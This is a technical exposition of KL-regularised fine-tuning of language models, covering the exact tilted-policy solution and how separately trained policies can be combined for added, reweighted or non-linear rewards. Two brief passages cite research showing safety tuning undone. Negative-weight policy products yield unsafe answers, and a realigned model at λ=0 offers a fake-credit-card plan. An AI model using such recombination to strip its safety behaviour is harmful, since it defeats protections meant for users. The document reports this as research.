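# Combining KL-regularised optimal policies when rewards are added or reweighted

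## Background: the KL-regularised objective and its exact solution

Developers usually train a language model on a large amount of text, then adjust it so that its responses score well on some measure of quality, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and the adjustment is called KL-regularised reinforcement learning. This objective has an exact solution, in which the starting model's probability for each response is multiplied by an exponential of the response's score, then rescaled so that the probabilities add to one. Since the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, the formula suggests that developers could train models separately for different goals and combine them afterwards without further training, though how well this works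 depends on the formula's assumptions.

### The objective

A language model takes a prompt x and produces a response y one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Multiplying the next-token probabilities along the way gives the probability of the whole response, which Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, write out with the chain rule:

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · … · π(yₙ|x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

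For each prompt, the model defines a distribution π over complete responses, called a policy in reinforcement learning. The model before reward training is the reference policy, π_ref.

A reward function r(x, y) assigns a number to each response. In the usual pipeline, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes, people compare two responses to the same prompt, a second network learns to predict their choices, and its output serves as the reward.

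Expected reward alone is a poor objective. If one response has a higher reward than all others, the optimal policy gives that response every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, stress that this collapse would happen even with sufficient exploration and a reward that captured human preferences perfectly, because the objective does not reward variety. A learned reward is also accurate only for text resembling its training data, so a policy that produces other kinds of text can earn high rewards for bad responses.

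The KL penalty addresses both troubles. For a given prompt the divergence of π from the reference policy is

KL(π || π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

The KL divergence KL(π || π_ref) is the average of log(π/π_ref) under π. It is never negative, and it is zero only when π and π_ref are equal. It is infinite if π gives any probability to a response that has zero probability under π_ref. It generally differs from KL(π_ref || π).

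The objective for a prompt is expected reward minus β times this divergence:

J(π) = E_π[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π || π_ref)

Here E_π means the average over responses drawn from π, and β is a positive number that sets how much reward is subtracted per unit of KL divergence from the reference. When β is large, the best policy stays near the reference and gains little reward. A smaller β allows the policy to move further, but Liu and colleagues warn that trained models may then overfit the reward and lose coherence. Training averages J over many prompts. An unrestricted policy's distribution can be chosen independently at each prompt, so maximising the average means maximising J at each prompt separately.

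### Completing the KL term

The maximum needs no calculus. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves it in a few lines by rewriting the objective as a single divergence. Both terms of J are averages under π, so they combine:

J(π) = E_π[ r − β log(π / π_ref) ] = −β · E_π[ log ( π / (π_ref · exp(r/β)) ) ]

The right-hand side is almost −β times a KL divergence. What spoils it is the quantity π_ref · exp(r/β), which is positive but does not in general add to one over all responses and so is not a distribution. Dividing by its total repairs this. Call the total Z(x), the normalising constant for the prompt:

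Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Now replace π_ref · exp(r/β) with Z(x) · π* in the expression for J. The logarithm splits, and Z(x) comes out of the average because it does not depend on y:

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π || π*)

The policy π appears only in the second term, which subtracts a non-negative quantity that is zero only at π = π*. So the maximum of J is β log Z(x), attained only by π*, the tilted policy for reward r. The argument requires Z(x) to be finite, which is always true if the set of responses is finite or the reward is bounded above (Dymetman, 2026, *Exponential families from a single KL identity*).

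The formula implies that, for two responses y₁ and y₂ to the same prompt x, the odds of y₁ relative to y₂ under π* are their odds under π_ref multiplied by exp((r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))/β). A reward advantage of about 0.69β doubles the odds, and twice that advantage quadruples them. A response with zero probability under π_ref also has zero probability under π*, whatever its reward.

Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, gives an example small enough to check by hand. A controller may bias a fair coin, with a penalty equal to the KL divergence from fairness and a further penalty of 1 for heads. In the present notation, heads has reward −1, tails has reward 0, and β = 1. The tilted weights are 0.5 · exp(−1) ≈ 0.184 for heads and 0.5 for tails. They total Z ≈ 0.684, so the optimal probability of heads is 0.184 / 0.684 ≈ 0.27, the value Todorov reports. The table compares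 this coin with two others.

| Coin | Expected reward | KL from the fair coin | J | KL to the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | −0.500 | 0 | −0.500 | 0.120 |
| Heads 27% of the time | −0.269 | 0.111 | −0.380 | 0 |
| Always tails | 0 | 0.693 | −0.693 | 0.313 |

The coin that always lands tails earns the most reward but has the worst score, below even that of the untouched coin. Lowering β to 0.5 would reduce the optimal probability of heads to about 0.12, and raising β to 2 would increase it to about 0.38.

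### How far another policy falls short

Subtracting J(π) from the maximum leaves an exact expression for what any other policy loses:

J(π*) − J(π) = β · KL(π || π*)

In the coin table, where β is 1, the last column shows how far each coin falls below −0.380. The identity holds for every policy, including very bad ones, so any approximation to π*, however it was obtained, falls short of the optimum by β times its divergence from π*, averaged over prompts.

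The identity also applies when the policy cannot equal π*, for example because a neural network with a fixed number of parameters can represent only some distributions. Dymetman's proposition on binary rewards shows that, within any such restricted set, the policy with the highest J is the one with the smallest KL(π || π*). That policy may still not closely resemble π*. The divergence is an average under π, so it penalises π heavily for producing responses that are rare under π*, but only mildly for neglecting some of the responses that are common under π*.

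Dymetman gives an example with a reward of 1 for correct outputs and 0 for the rest. As β shrinks towards zero, the tilted policy approaches the reference policy restricted to correct outputs, with their relative frequencies intact. He then compares two candidates on a set of five possible outputs. One is correct 93% of the time and nearly reproduces those frequencies, with a total variation distance of 0.07 from the limit (total variation runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common). The other is correct 98% of the time but puts most of its probability on a single output, at a distance of 0.54. For small enough β, the second candidate has the higher J, because its advantage in correctness outweighs the KL term, which shrinks with β. Dymetman argues that the same pressure drives real networks towards a handful of correct answers. The exact solution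 therefore describes an ideal, and a trained model may differ from it in ways that barely affect J.

### Reading a reward back from a policy

The tilted policy π* stays the same when the reward gains a term f(x) that depends only on the prompt x. For example, a grader might add f(x) points to every response because the prompt is hard. This multiplies both the numerator of π* and each term of the sum Z(x) by exp(f(x)/β), so the factor cancels. Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent when they differ only by such a term, and prove that equivalent rewards have the same optimal policy. Multiplying the reward by a constant does change the policy, since it has the same effect as dividing β by that constant.

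Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and rearranging turns it around:

r(x, y) = β · log [ π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β log Z(x)

The logarithm on the right, log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x), is the policy's log-ratio on response y. It measures how far training has moved the log-probability of that response. Multiplying it by β gives the implicit reward. For the optimal coin, the implicit rewards are −0.62 for heads and 0.38 for tails. They differ by exactly 1, as the original rewards do, and adding β log Z = −0.38 to both gives the original rewards, −1 and 0.

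The inversion works even for policies that didn't come from maximising a reward. If a policy π gives positive probability to the same responses as π_ref, we can use its implicit reward as the reward. The tilted weights are then π_ref · (π/π_ref) = π, which already sum to 1, so the tilted policy is π itself. Every such policy is therefore exactly optimal for some reward, which is unique up to a term that depends only on the prompt. For example, a model whose training stopped early is still an exact optimum, but for a somewhat different reward from the one its developers intended.

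The ambiguity is convenient because Z(x), a sum over every possible response, cannot be computed in practice. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of 100 tokens alone. The log-ratio on a given response requires only one pass through each of the two models.

Rafailov and colleagues based Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a training method, on this inversion. In the standard model of human choice, the probability of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards, so β log Z(x) cancels and developers can fit the policy to preference data without a separate reward model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also presents the closed form, and the link it makes between rewards and policies, as the method's key idea.

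### Origins of the formula

Distributions of this form long predate language models, and physicists call them Gibbs or Boltzmann distributions. *Online Markov decision processes with Kullback-Leibler control cost* (2014) recounts that they arise from minimising a free energy, which combines an average energy with a divergence from a base distribution. Negative reward corresponds to energy and β to temperature.

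The idea entered control theory, the study of how to steer a system at least cost, through two papers in the mid-2000s. Kappen, in *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems*, studied systems that move continuously under random noise and found that the lowest possible future cost is a free energy with the noise as its temperature. Todorov, in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, studied systems that jump between discrete states. He penalised the controller by the KL divergence between the transition probabilities it imposes and those the system would follow on its own, and derived the best transitions in closed form. Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, then showed that the optimal distribution over whole trajectories is the uncontrolled distribution times the exponential of minus the total cost, normalised.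 Replacing trajectories with responses and the cost with minus the reward gives the tilted policy with β = 1.

In the same literature, *Compositionality of optimal control laws* (Todorov, 2009) gives an early method for combining solutions, building an optimal controller from simpler ones. The method applies when the exponentiated final costs are added, rather than the costs themselves.

Korbak and colleagues trace the KL-penalised objective for language models to work by Jaques and co-authors in 2017 and 2019, and its use with human feedback to Ziegler and co-authors in 2019. Dymetman writes, in an account of exponential families, that researchers who fine-tuned language models largely rediscovered the control-theory results. Korbak and colleagues also interpret the formula in Bayesian terms, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as evidence.

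### One training run for every mixture

The formula gives the optimal policy for one reward and one value of β, but people rarely agree on one reward. The operator of a medical service may give caution more weight than brevity, the operator of a programming tool may do the reverse, and either may change the weights after seeing the model in use. Under the standard approach, each change requires another training run. Liu and colleagues note that choosing β alone involves training a model at each of several values and comparing the results, which is computationally demanding for large models.

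With three rewards, and weights that sum to one in steps of a tenth, there are 66 possible mixtures, so a developer who wanted to compare them all would need to train 66 models. Three of these mixtures put all the weight on a single reward. The exponential form suggests that the optimal policies for these three determine all the others through a product of probabilities. If so, the other 63 training runs might be unnecessary.

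## What adding or reweighting rewards does to the optimal policy

Let r₁, …, rₙ be reward functions, and let π₁, …, πₙ be the tilted policies for them, all with the same reference policy and the same β. Suppose a developer wants the optimal policy for a weighted sum of these rewards:

r(x, y) = w₁r₁(x, y) + … + wₙrₙ(x, y)

The tilted policy for r is a product of powers of π_ref and the policies π_i.

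### The weighted-product rule

Rearranging the formula for a tilted policy isolates the exponential of its reward:

exp(r_i/β) = Z_i(x) · π_i / π_ref

Raising each of these to the power w_i and multiplying them together gives the exponential of the combined reward:

exp(r/β) = [ Π_i Z_i(x)^(w_i) ] · Π_i (π_i / π_ref)^(w_i)

The tilted policy for r is π_ref · exp(r/β), rescaled to add to one. The expression in square brackets has the same value for every response to a given prompt, so the rescaling removes it. Collecting the powers of π_ref leaves

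π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 − Σw_i) · Π_i π_i(y|x)^(w_i)

where ∝ means "equal up to a factor that depends only on the prompt". This is the full-response product: it multiplies the probabilities of whole responses and has one normalising constant per prompt. (Multiplying next-token probabilities instead, as a practical system would, generally gives a different distribution.) Liu and colleagues derive the rule in an appendix for any real weights. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, use it to predict what training on a new reward would produce.

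The rule is easier to remember in logarithms:

log π* = log π_ref + Σ_i w_i (log π_i − log π_ref) + a term that depends only on x

Each bracket is a policy's log-ratio. To combine rewards, one adds up the weighted log-ratios and applies the total to the reference policy once.

Every policy involved must give positive probability to the same responses, and the normalising constant must be finite. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) lists both conditions for the exact solution. Finite constants for the separate rewards don't guarantee a finite constant for their sum. Suppose there is exactly one response of each length n, with reference probability 2⁻ⁿ, and the reward makes exp(r/β) equal to 1.5ⁿ. The normalising constant is then Z = 0.75 + 0.75² + … = 3. Adding the reward to itself changes the terms to 1.125ⁿ, whose sum is infinite, so the doubled reward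 has no optimal policy. This can't happen if responses have a maximum length, or if the weights are non-negative and sum to at most one.

The derivation also assumes that each π_i is exactly optimal for r_i. A trained policy may not be, but it is exactly optimal for its own implicit reward. The full-response product is therefore exactly optimal for the weighted sum of the implicit rewards, however the developers trained the policies. That sum may differ from the reward they intended.

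### Averages, sums and differences

An example with three possible responses shows the effect of the weights. The table gives the reference policy, the two exponentiated rewards and the two tilted policies. The normalising constants are Z₁ = 1.6 and Z₂ = 2.

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| π_ref | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| exp(r₁/β) | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| exp(r₂/β) | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| π₁ | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.250 |
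| π₂ | 0.300 | 0.600 | 0.100 |

The next table applies the rule to several combinations of r₁ and r₂. Tilting π_ref directly by the combined reward gives the same numbers.

| Combined reward | Full-response product | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¼r₁ + ¼r₂ | π_ref^½ · π₁^¼ · π₂^¼ | 0.471 | 0.396 | 0.132 |
| ½r₁ + ½r₂ | π₁^½ · π₂^½ | 0.347 | 0.490 | 0.163 |
| r₁ + r₂ | π₁ · π₂ / π_ref | 0.158 | 0.632 | 0.211 |
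| r₁ − r₂ | π_ref · π₁ / π₂ | 0.632 | 0.158 | 0.211 |
| 2r₁ − r₂ | π₁² / π₂ | 0.353 | 0.176 | 0.471 |

When the weights sum to one, the exponent on π_ref is zero, so a developer needs only the trained policies to compute the product. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) works with this case. The reference still affects the result, because each π_i contains one factor of π_ref and the weighted product keeps exactly one. If the weights are also non-negative, the product is a weighted geometric mean of the policies, which statisticians and *Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition* (2026) call a logarithmic opinion pool. It is the distribution π that minimises the weighted average of the divergences KL(π || π_i), so it is a compromise between the policies even when rewards are not considered.

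For a plain sum of two rewards, both weights are 1 and the exponent on π_ref is −1. The optimal policy is π₁π₂/π_ref, so computing it requires the reference policy as well as the two trained ones. In the example, this policy is further from π_ref than the policy for the average, because r₁ + r₂ is twice the average and doubling a reward has the same effect as halving β. More generally, if the weights sum to a positive number s, the combined reward is s times a weighted average, so its optimal policy is the one for that average with β/s in place of β. The ratios between the weights therefore determine the compromise between the rewards, and s determines how far the policy moves from the reference.

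Giving a reward a negative weight means dividing by its policy instead of multiplying. The reward 2r₁ − r₂ favours responses that score well on r₁ and badly on r₂, and its optimal policy is proportional to π₁²/π₂. In the example, y₃ becomes the most likely response at 0.471, although neither π₁ nor π₂ gives it more than 0.25. Shi and colleagues use negative weights to reverse an objective. They combine one policy tuned on judgements of which answer is better with another tuned on judgements of which is safer, using weights as extreme as 5 for the first and −4 for the second, to get unsafe answers without training a model to be unsafe.

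Division also makes the formula more sensitive to errors in small probabilities. Suppose a trained policy gives some response a hundredth of the probability that the exact optimum would. With a weight of 1, the response becomes a hundred times too rare relative to the others, which seldom matters if it was already rare, but with a weight of −1 it becomes a hundred times too common, and a response that should almost never appear may appear often.

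### Counting the reference twice

Combining two policies to satisfy two rewards requires dividing their product by π_ref, which is easy to forget because multiplying the policies seems natural. In the example, the products of the probabilities in π₁ and π₂ are 0.1125, 0.225 and 0.025. Normalising these by their sum, 0.3625, gives the bare product in the table, which omits the division by π_ref.

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
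|---|---|---|---|
| Bare product, π₁π₂ | 0.310 | 0.621 | 0.069 |
| Optimum for r₁ + r₂, π₁π₂/π_ref | 0.158 | 0.632 | 0.211 |

The responses y₂ and y₃ have the same total reward, since 2 · 4 = 4 · 2, so their relative odds under the optimal policy are 3 to 1, the same as under π_ref. Under the bare product the odds are 9 to 1, because π₁ and π₂ each include the 3 to 1 reference odds as a factor, and multiplying the two policies squares it.

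The bare product is proportional to π_ref² · exp((r₁ + r₂)/β), which is the exact optimum for a different reward, r₁ + r₂ + β log π_ref. The extra term rewards responses for being likely under the reference policy, on top of the KL penalty that already favours them. Any policy's shortfall is β times its divergence from the optimum. In the example, the shortfall is about 0.12β for the bare product and about 0.50β for the reference policy, so the bare product still achieves most of the possible gain.

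The error grows with the number of policies and the length of responses. A bare product of n policies contains π_ref to the power n, and the reference probabilities of two long responses may differ by much more than a factor of 3. If their log-probabilities under π_ref differ by 20, the bare product of two policies gets their relative odds wrong by a factor of e²⁰, or nearly 500 million. Taking the square root of the bare product avoids double counting, but it gives the optimum for the average of the two rewards instead of their sum.

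### Why the separate normalising constants do no harm

The rule works without Z₁(x) and Z₂(x) because neither depends on the response. Leaving them out multiplies the weight of every response to the prompt by the same factor, which the final normalisation cancels.

For the plain sum in the example, the values of π₁π₂/π_ref before normalisation are 0.1875, 0.75 and 0.25. Their total is 1.1875. Tilting π_ref directly by r₁ + r₂ gives the weights 0.6, 2.4 and 0.8, with total Z₁₂ = 3.8. The two sets of numbers are proportional, and the ratio between their totals is Z₁Z₂ = 3.2. So the total that the developer has to divide by is

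Z₁₂ / (Z₁Z₂) = 3.8 / 3.2 = 1.1875

This number measures how far the two tilts agree. It is the average of (π₁/π_ref) · (π₂/π_ref) over responses drawn from the reference policy. Each ratio averages exactly 1 under π_ref, so the number equals 1 plus their covariance. It is above 1 when training for either reward tends to raise the probability of the same responses, exactly 1 when the ratios are uncorrelated under π_ref, and below 1 when the tilts tend to favour different responses. If r₂ were the exact opposite of r₁, with exponentials 1, ½ and ¼, the number would be about 0.81.

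The maximum of J for a reward is β log Z, so the maximum for the summed reward here exceeds the sum of the two separate maxima by β log 1.1875, or about 0.17β. When the rewards conflict, the logarithm is negative and the maximum for the summed reward is below that total.

The figure of 1.1875 is for the plain sum. If the weights are non-negative and sum to one, the total before normalisation is at most 1, by Hölder's inequality. If all the weights are also positive, the total equals 1 only when the policies are identical. For the equal average in the example, the total is about 0.97.

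### Different values of β and different references

Developers who train policies separately may not use the same β. Since only the ratio of reward to β matters, the optimal policy for r_i with coefficient β_i is also the optimal policy for the reward (β/β_i) · r_i with coefficient β. To count r_i with weight w_i under the target β, the exponent on π_i has to undo that factor:

π* ∝ π_ref^(1 − Σa_i) · Π_i π_i^(a_i), with a_i = w_i β_i / β

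Suppose that β₁ = 0.05 and β₂ = 0.2, the target is β = 0.1, and each reward has weight one half. Then a₁ = 0.5 · 0.05/0.1 = 0.25 and a₂ = 0.5 · 0.2/0.1 = 1, and the exponent on the reference is 1 − 1.25 = −0.25. The first policy has the smaller exponent because its low β let the reward move it further from the reference, so each unit of its log-ratio corresponds to less reward. If the developer had used one half for both exponents, the result would have been optimal for r₁ + 0.25r₂ at the target β, with the first reward counting four times as much as the second. The reference would also have dropped out of the formula, leaving no visible sign of the mistake.

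The same correction is necessary when the rewards have different scales, and the developer must know both the scales and β to apply it. Some training methods discard the reward's scale, in which case β alone does not determine the right exponent.

With a single policy and weight 1, the rule can change β after training. Changing β to β′ gives exponent β/β′ on the policy and 1 − β/β′ on the reference. Liu and colleagues call the exponent on the policy λ and the operation realignment. The result is the reference policy at λ = 0 and the trained policy at λ = 1. Values between 0 and 1 give a stronger penalty than in training, and values above 1 give a weaker one. In the three-response example, halving β for π₁ means λ = 2, and π₁²/π_ref gives probabilities of about 0.18, 0.35 and 0.47.

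Liu and colleagues show how responses change with λ by asking Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, for instructions on making a fake credit card. At λ = 0 the model gives a plan, and at λ = 1 it advises against the idea. Although the formula still applies at λ = 10, the quality of the text declines. The model still gives a warning, but the words begin to run together.

Hamidieh and colleagues apply the same adjustment when combining several policies. They multiply all the weighted log-ratios by a common strength γ. For distributions over full responses, this is equivalent to replacing β with β/γ.

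The log-ratios can also tilt a different reference policy. Shi and colleagues use this to explain proxy-tuning, a method in which developers train a small model and apply the change in its predictions to a large model that they leave untrained. Write π_small for the small model before training and π_large for the large one. The combined policy is

π ∝ π_large · Π_i (π_i / π_small)^(w_i)

where each π_i is a version of the small model trained for one reward. For whole responses, this is the exact optimum for the weighted implicit rewards with the large model as the reference. The small model has to divide the product even when the weights sum to one, because its own preferences among responses should not carry over to the large model.

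### Combinations that do not factor

The weights can depend on the prompt, because the optimisation is separate for each prompt and Z_i(x) raised to the power w_i(x) is the same for every response to that prompt. For example, a developer could give caution a weight of 0.8 on medical questions and 0.2 elsewhere.

When the weights on the rewards depend on the response, taking each response's probability from the matching policy and normalising can give the wrong policy. Suppose the reward is r₁ for y₁ and y₂ but r₂ for y₃. The correct tilted weights are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2, which give probabilities of 0.429, 0.429 and 0.143. Taking the first two probabilities from π₁ and the last from π₂ gives 0.375, 0.375 and 0.1, which normalise to 0.441, 0.441 and 0.118. Normalising doesn't correct the error because π₁ divides the first two tilted weights by Z₁ = 1.6, while π₂ divides the last by Z₂ = 2, and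 no single factor can undo both divisions.

In the example, this switch between rewards is also the minimum of r₁ and r₂. A developer might want the minimum so that an excellent score on one measure can't make up for a bad score on the other. Finding it requires knowing which reward is lower for each response, but the policies determine each reward only up to an unknown shift β log Z_i(x). If the constants Z_i(x) were known, comparing Z₁π₁ with Z₂π₂ would show which reward is lower. Comparing π₁ with π₂ is not enough, since y₁ has equal rewards but probabilities of 0.375 and 0.3 under the two policies.

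The same problem arises with a thresholded reward, which is 1 when r₁ exceeds some cut-off and 0 otherwise. A fixed cut-off on the log-ratio of π₁ corresponds to a different cut-off on r₁ for each prompt, depending on Z₁(x).

It is possible to say exactly which combinations are immune. Let g(r₁, …, rₙ) be any continuous function of the rewards. Shifting the rewards by unknown constants c₁, …, cₙ is harmless only if it shifts g by an amount that doesn't depend on the rewards themselves:

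g(r + c) = g(r) + h(c)

Setting r = 0 shows that h(c) = g(c) − g(0). So g(r) − g(0) is additive, and every continuous additive function is linear. If the rewards can take any values, weighted sums (with or without an added constant) are therefore the only continuous combinations that can be used without knowing the normalising constants.

Some set of exponents may still happen to work for a particular non-linear reward. In the three-response example, raising π_ref, π₁ and π₂ each to the power one third reproduces the optimum for the minimum exactly. This is possible because there are only three responses, and two log-ratios can be combined to match any target on three responses. If we add a fourth response with both exponentials equal to 4, no exponents fit all four. The first three responses require an exponent of one third on each policy, which tilts the fourth by 16^(1/3) ≈ 2.5, but the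 minimum requires a tilt of 4.

Hamidieh and colleagues bound the error from such a mismatch. If the target reward stays within ε of a weighted sum of implicit rewards, after allowing for a shift that depends only on the prompt, then the full-response product's divergence from the true optimum is at most ε²/(2β²). The minimum of two rewards equals their average minus half the gap between them. If the gap never exceeds d, the minimum is within d/4 of the average shifted down by d/4, so the equally weighted product has a divergence of at most d²/(32β²) from the optimum for the minimum. This bound is about 0.03 for d = β, which is negligible, and about 3 for d = 10β, which guarantees very little. The average can therefore replace the minimum when the rewards nearly agree, but a minimum is meant for responses on which they disagree.

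A more direct remedy is to treat the non-linear term as another reward and train a policy for it. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) trains one policy for each of N rewards and another for a non-linear function ψ of all of them, then combines the N + 1 policies as products and quotients. These policies do not depend on the weights, so a user can choose the weights after training. Changing ψ, however, requires retraining its policy.

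### A soft maximum gives a mixture

One non-linear combination has a simple exact answer. The soft maximum of several rewards is

r(x, y) = β log Σ_i exp(r_i(x, y)/β)

It is never less than the largest of the n rewards and exceeds it by at most β log n, so a response scores well if it does well on any one of them. Exponentiating removes the logarithm and leaves a sum where a weighted sum of rewards would have left a product:

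π* ∝ Σ_i π_ref · exp(r_i/β) = Σ_i Z_i(x) π_i

The optimal policy is a mixture, sampled by picking a policy π_i with probability Z_i/ΣZ_j and then drawing a whole response from it. In the three-response example, the probabilities of picking π₁ and π₂ are 1.6/3.6 ≈ 0.44 and 2/3.6 ≈ 0.56, and the mixture is (0.333, 0.5, 0.167).

The right mixing proportions here depend on constants such as Z₁, which cannot be determined from the policies alone. Suppose a change of grading adds β log 10 to r₁ for every response to the prompt. The policy π₁ stays the same, and so does the optimal policy for any fixed weighted sum of the rewards. But Z₁ rises from 1.6 to 16, the probability of picking π₁ rises from 0.44 to 0.89, and the mixture becomes (0.367, 0.4, 0.233).

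Todorov's result from 2009 on composing control laws is this rule in the language of costs. *Compositionality of optimal control laws* considers several control problems that share the same dynamics and running costs but have different final costs f_k, and a new problem whose final cost is

f = −log Σ_k w_k exp(−f_k)

Todorov defines the desirability z_k of a state as the exponential of minus the lowest expected future cost from there. Desirability satisfies a linear equation, so if the new problem's desirability is a weighted sum of the z_k at the final states, it is the same weighted sum everywhere. The optimal controller for the new problem is then a mixture of the old controllers, in which controller k has the share

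w_k z_k(x) / Σ_s w_s z_s(x)

For text, the desirability at the start of a response is Z_k(x), so the shares at the start are those of the mixture above with weights w_k added. The shares change as the system moves between states.

Todorov points out that in problems with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, the solution of each separate problem includes additive constants that don't affect its own controller and that engineers rarely compute. Combining the controllers requires these constants, because they determine each controller's share of the mixture.

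In his model of arm movement, mixing the optimal controllers for two distant targets produces a controller that takes the hand to one target or the other, depending on where the hand starts, and that can switch targets if something pushes the hand on the way. A controller for the sum of the two costs would instead move the hand to end points that are acceptable for both. Similarly, in a language model with one reward for brevity and another for detail, the mixture would give some brief answers and some detailed ones, while the product would favour answers that are tolerable on both counts.

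### Penalties other than the KL divergence

The product form comes from the logarithm in the KL divergence. Shi and colleagues work out what replaces it for a wider family of penalties, the f-divergences, which have the form

D_f(π || π_ref) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · f( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The choice f(u) = u log u gives the KL divergence in the objective so far. Write f′ for the derivative of f. Maximising expected reward minus β times this penalty gives, for each reward,

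f′(π_i / π_ref) = r_i/β − Z_i(x)

where Z_i(x) now stands for whatever shift makes the probabilities add to one. The optimal policy for a weighted sum, with weights that sum to one, therefore satisfies

f′(π* / π_ref) = Σ_i w_i f′(π_i / π_ref) − Z(x)

For the KL divergence, f′ is a logarithm plus a constant, so averaging the values of f′ means multiplying the policies. Other penalties have a different f′, so they combine the policies differently. The table gives the resulting policies, where u_i = π_i/π_ref.

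| Penalty | Optimal policy for Σ w_i r_i |
|---|---|
| KL(π \|\| π_ref) | π_ref · exp(−Z) · Π u_i^(w_i) |
| Forward KL, KL(π_ref \|\| π) | π_ref / (Z + Σ w_i/u_i) |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | π_ref / (exp(Z) · Π(1 + 1/u_i)^(w_i) − 1) |
| α-divergence | π_ref / (αZ + Σ w_i/u_i^α)^(1/α) |

In the first row, Z contributes the same factor for every response, so normalising once removes it. In the other rows, Z appears inside an expression that also depends on the response, so computing the probabilities requires finding the value of Z first.

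If π₁ and π₂ from the example are instead the optimal policies for two rewards under the forward KL penalty, then with equal weights the correct Z is about −0.053 and the optimal policy is roughly (0.343, 0.502, 0.154). Setting Z to zero and rescaling at the end gives (0.355, 0.492, 0.152). The error is small here, but the KL rule doesn't have it.

Z is easy to compute for three responses but infeasible to compute for all possible texts. Shi and colleagues therefore leave it out and justify the resulting formula by a different problem, which is to find the response most likely under π_ref among all responses whose combined reward reaches a certain threshold. They prove that the response with the highest value under the formula solves this problem. This supports using the formula to search for a single best response, but it does not show that the formula gives the right distribution to sample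 from.

For some penalties, no combination rule can work. The penalties in the table share a property that Shi and colleagues call a barrier, meaning that the derivative f′ has no finite value at zero. The optimal policy therefore gives every response a positive probability, and each response's reward can still be read from the policy. Total variation and the chi-squared divergence lack this property, so their optimal policies can give some responses a probability of exactly zero, and the policy then no longer shows how the rewards of those responses differ.

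Shi and colleagues illustrate the loss with the extreme case of no penalty and four responses. The reward r₁ is 1 for y₁ and −1 for y₂, and r₂ is the reverse. Of the other two responses, y₃ and y₄, one scores ½ on both rewards and the other scores 0 on both. The optimal policy for r₁ always gives y₁, and the one for r₂ always gives y₂. The response that scores ½ on both rewards is best for their average, but neither policy ever produces it, and one cannot tell from the two policies whether it is y₃ or y₄. The paper's theorem extends this failure to every penalty without a barrier. For any method that uses only the weights, the reference and the separate policies, there are rewards for which its result falls arbitrarily far short of the best policy.

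## The Bayesian reading: reference model as prior, rewards as evidence

Under Bayes' rule, the probability of a hypothesis given the evidence (the posterior) is proportional to its probability beforehand (the prior) times the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis holds (the likelihood). The tilted policy has the same form, and Korbak and colleagues treat it as an actual posterior. The hypotheses are the possible responses to a prompt, π_ref is the prior and exp(r/β) is the likelihood. Combining separately trained policies then becomes the statistical problem of merging posteriors computed from the same prior and different evidence.

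### A reward as the chance of passing a test

A likelihood needs an event, so Korbak and colleagues introduce a binary variable O and, taking β = 1, let exp(r) be the probability that O = 1 for a given response. The reward can't be positive, since a probability can't exceed one. In their example, the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive. The posterior is then the distribution of the reference policy's responses given that they are inoffensive, and Z is the share of its responses that are inoffensive.

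The three-response example from the previous section fits this pattern once its r₁ rewards are shifted. Subtracting the largest reward from all three leaves the policy unchanged and turns the exponentiated rewards from 1, 2 and 4 into ¼, ½ and 1, which can serve as probabilities of passing a test. A response sampled from the reference policy then passes with probability 0.6 · ¼ + 0.3 · ½ + 0.1 · 1 = 0.4. Among passing responses, the shares of y₁, y₂ and y₃ are 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25, which are their probabilities under π₁.

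Training corresponds to variational inference, a technique that approximates a posterior by searching a family of manageable distributions for the closest one. For any policy π,

log P(O = 1) ≥ E_π[r]/β − KL(π || π_ref)

The right-hand side is J(π)/β. It is smaller than the left-hand side by KL(π || π*), the same divergence that measured a policy's shortfall from the optimum. In the example, the left-hand side is log 0.4, about −0.916. The untrained reference policy gives a bound of −1.040, and π₁ gives a bound equal to the left-hand side.

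Korbak and colleagues infer that KL-regularised training succeeds because it approaches a target distribution, not because it maximises reward. Their evidence is that reinforcement learning without the KL term collapses, whereas generative distributional control, which minimises a KL divergence in the other direction and isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning, gets results comparable to those of KL-regularised training. This comparison shows that reward maximisation is unnecessary. It is weaker evidence that approaching the posterior explains the success, because other restraints on how far a policy moves might work as well.

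### Choosing a target and approximating it

The Bayesian reading separates modelling, which is choosing the target distribution, from inference, which is finding a way to sample from it, at least approximately. Training usually merges the two. Exponentiating a reward is one way to choose a target. Another is a hard constraint, which Korbak and colleagues suggest for a dialogue system that must never curse. They set b(y) to 1 for responses without a curse word and 0 for the rest, and make the target proportional to π_ref · b. This gives responses with curses zero probability and preserves the relative frequencies of all others.

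Inference can then proceed by training a model or by changing how it generates text, for instance by discarding unacceptable responses and sampling again. A project can fail because its target does not match what people want, or because its model approximates a good target badly.

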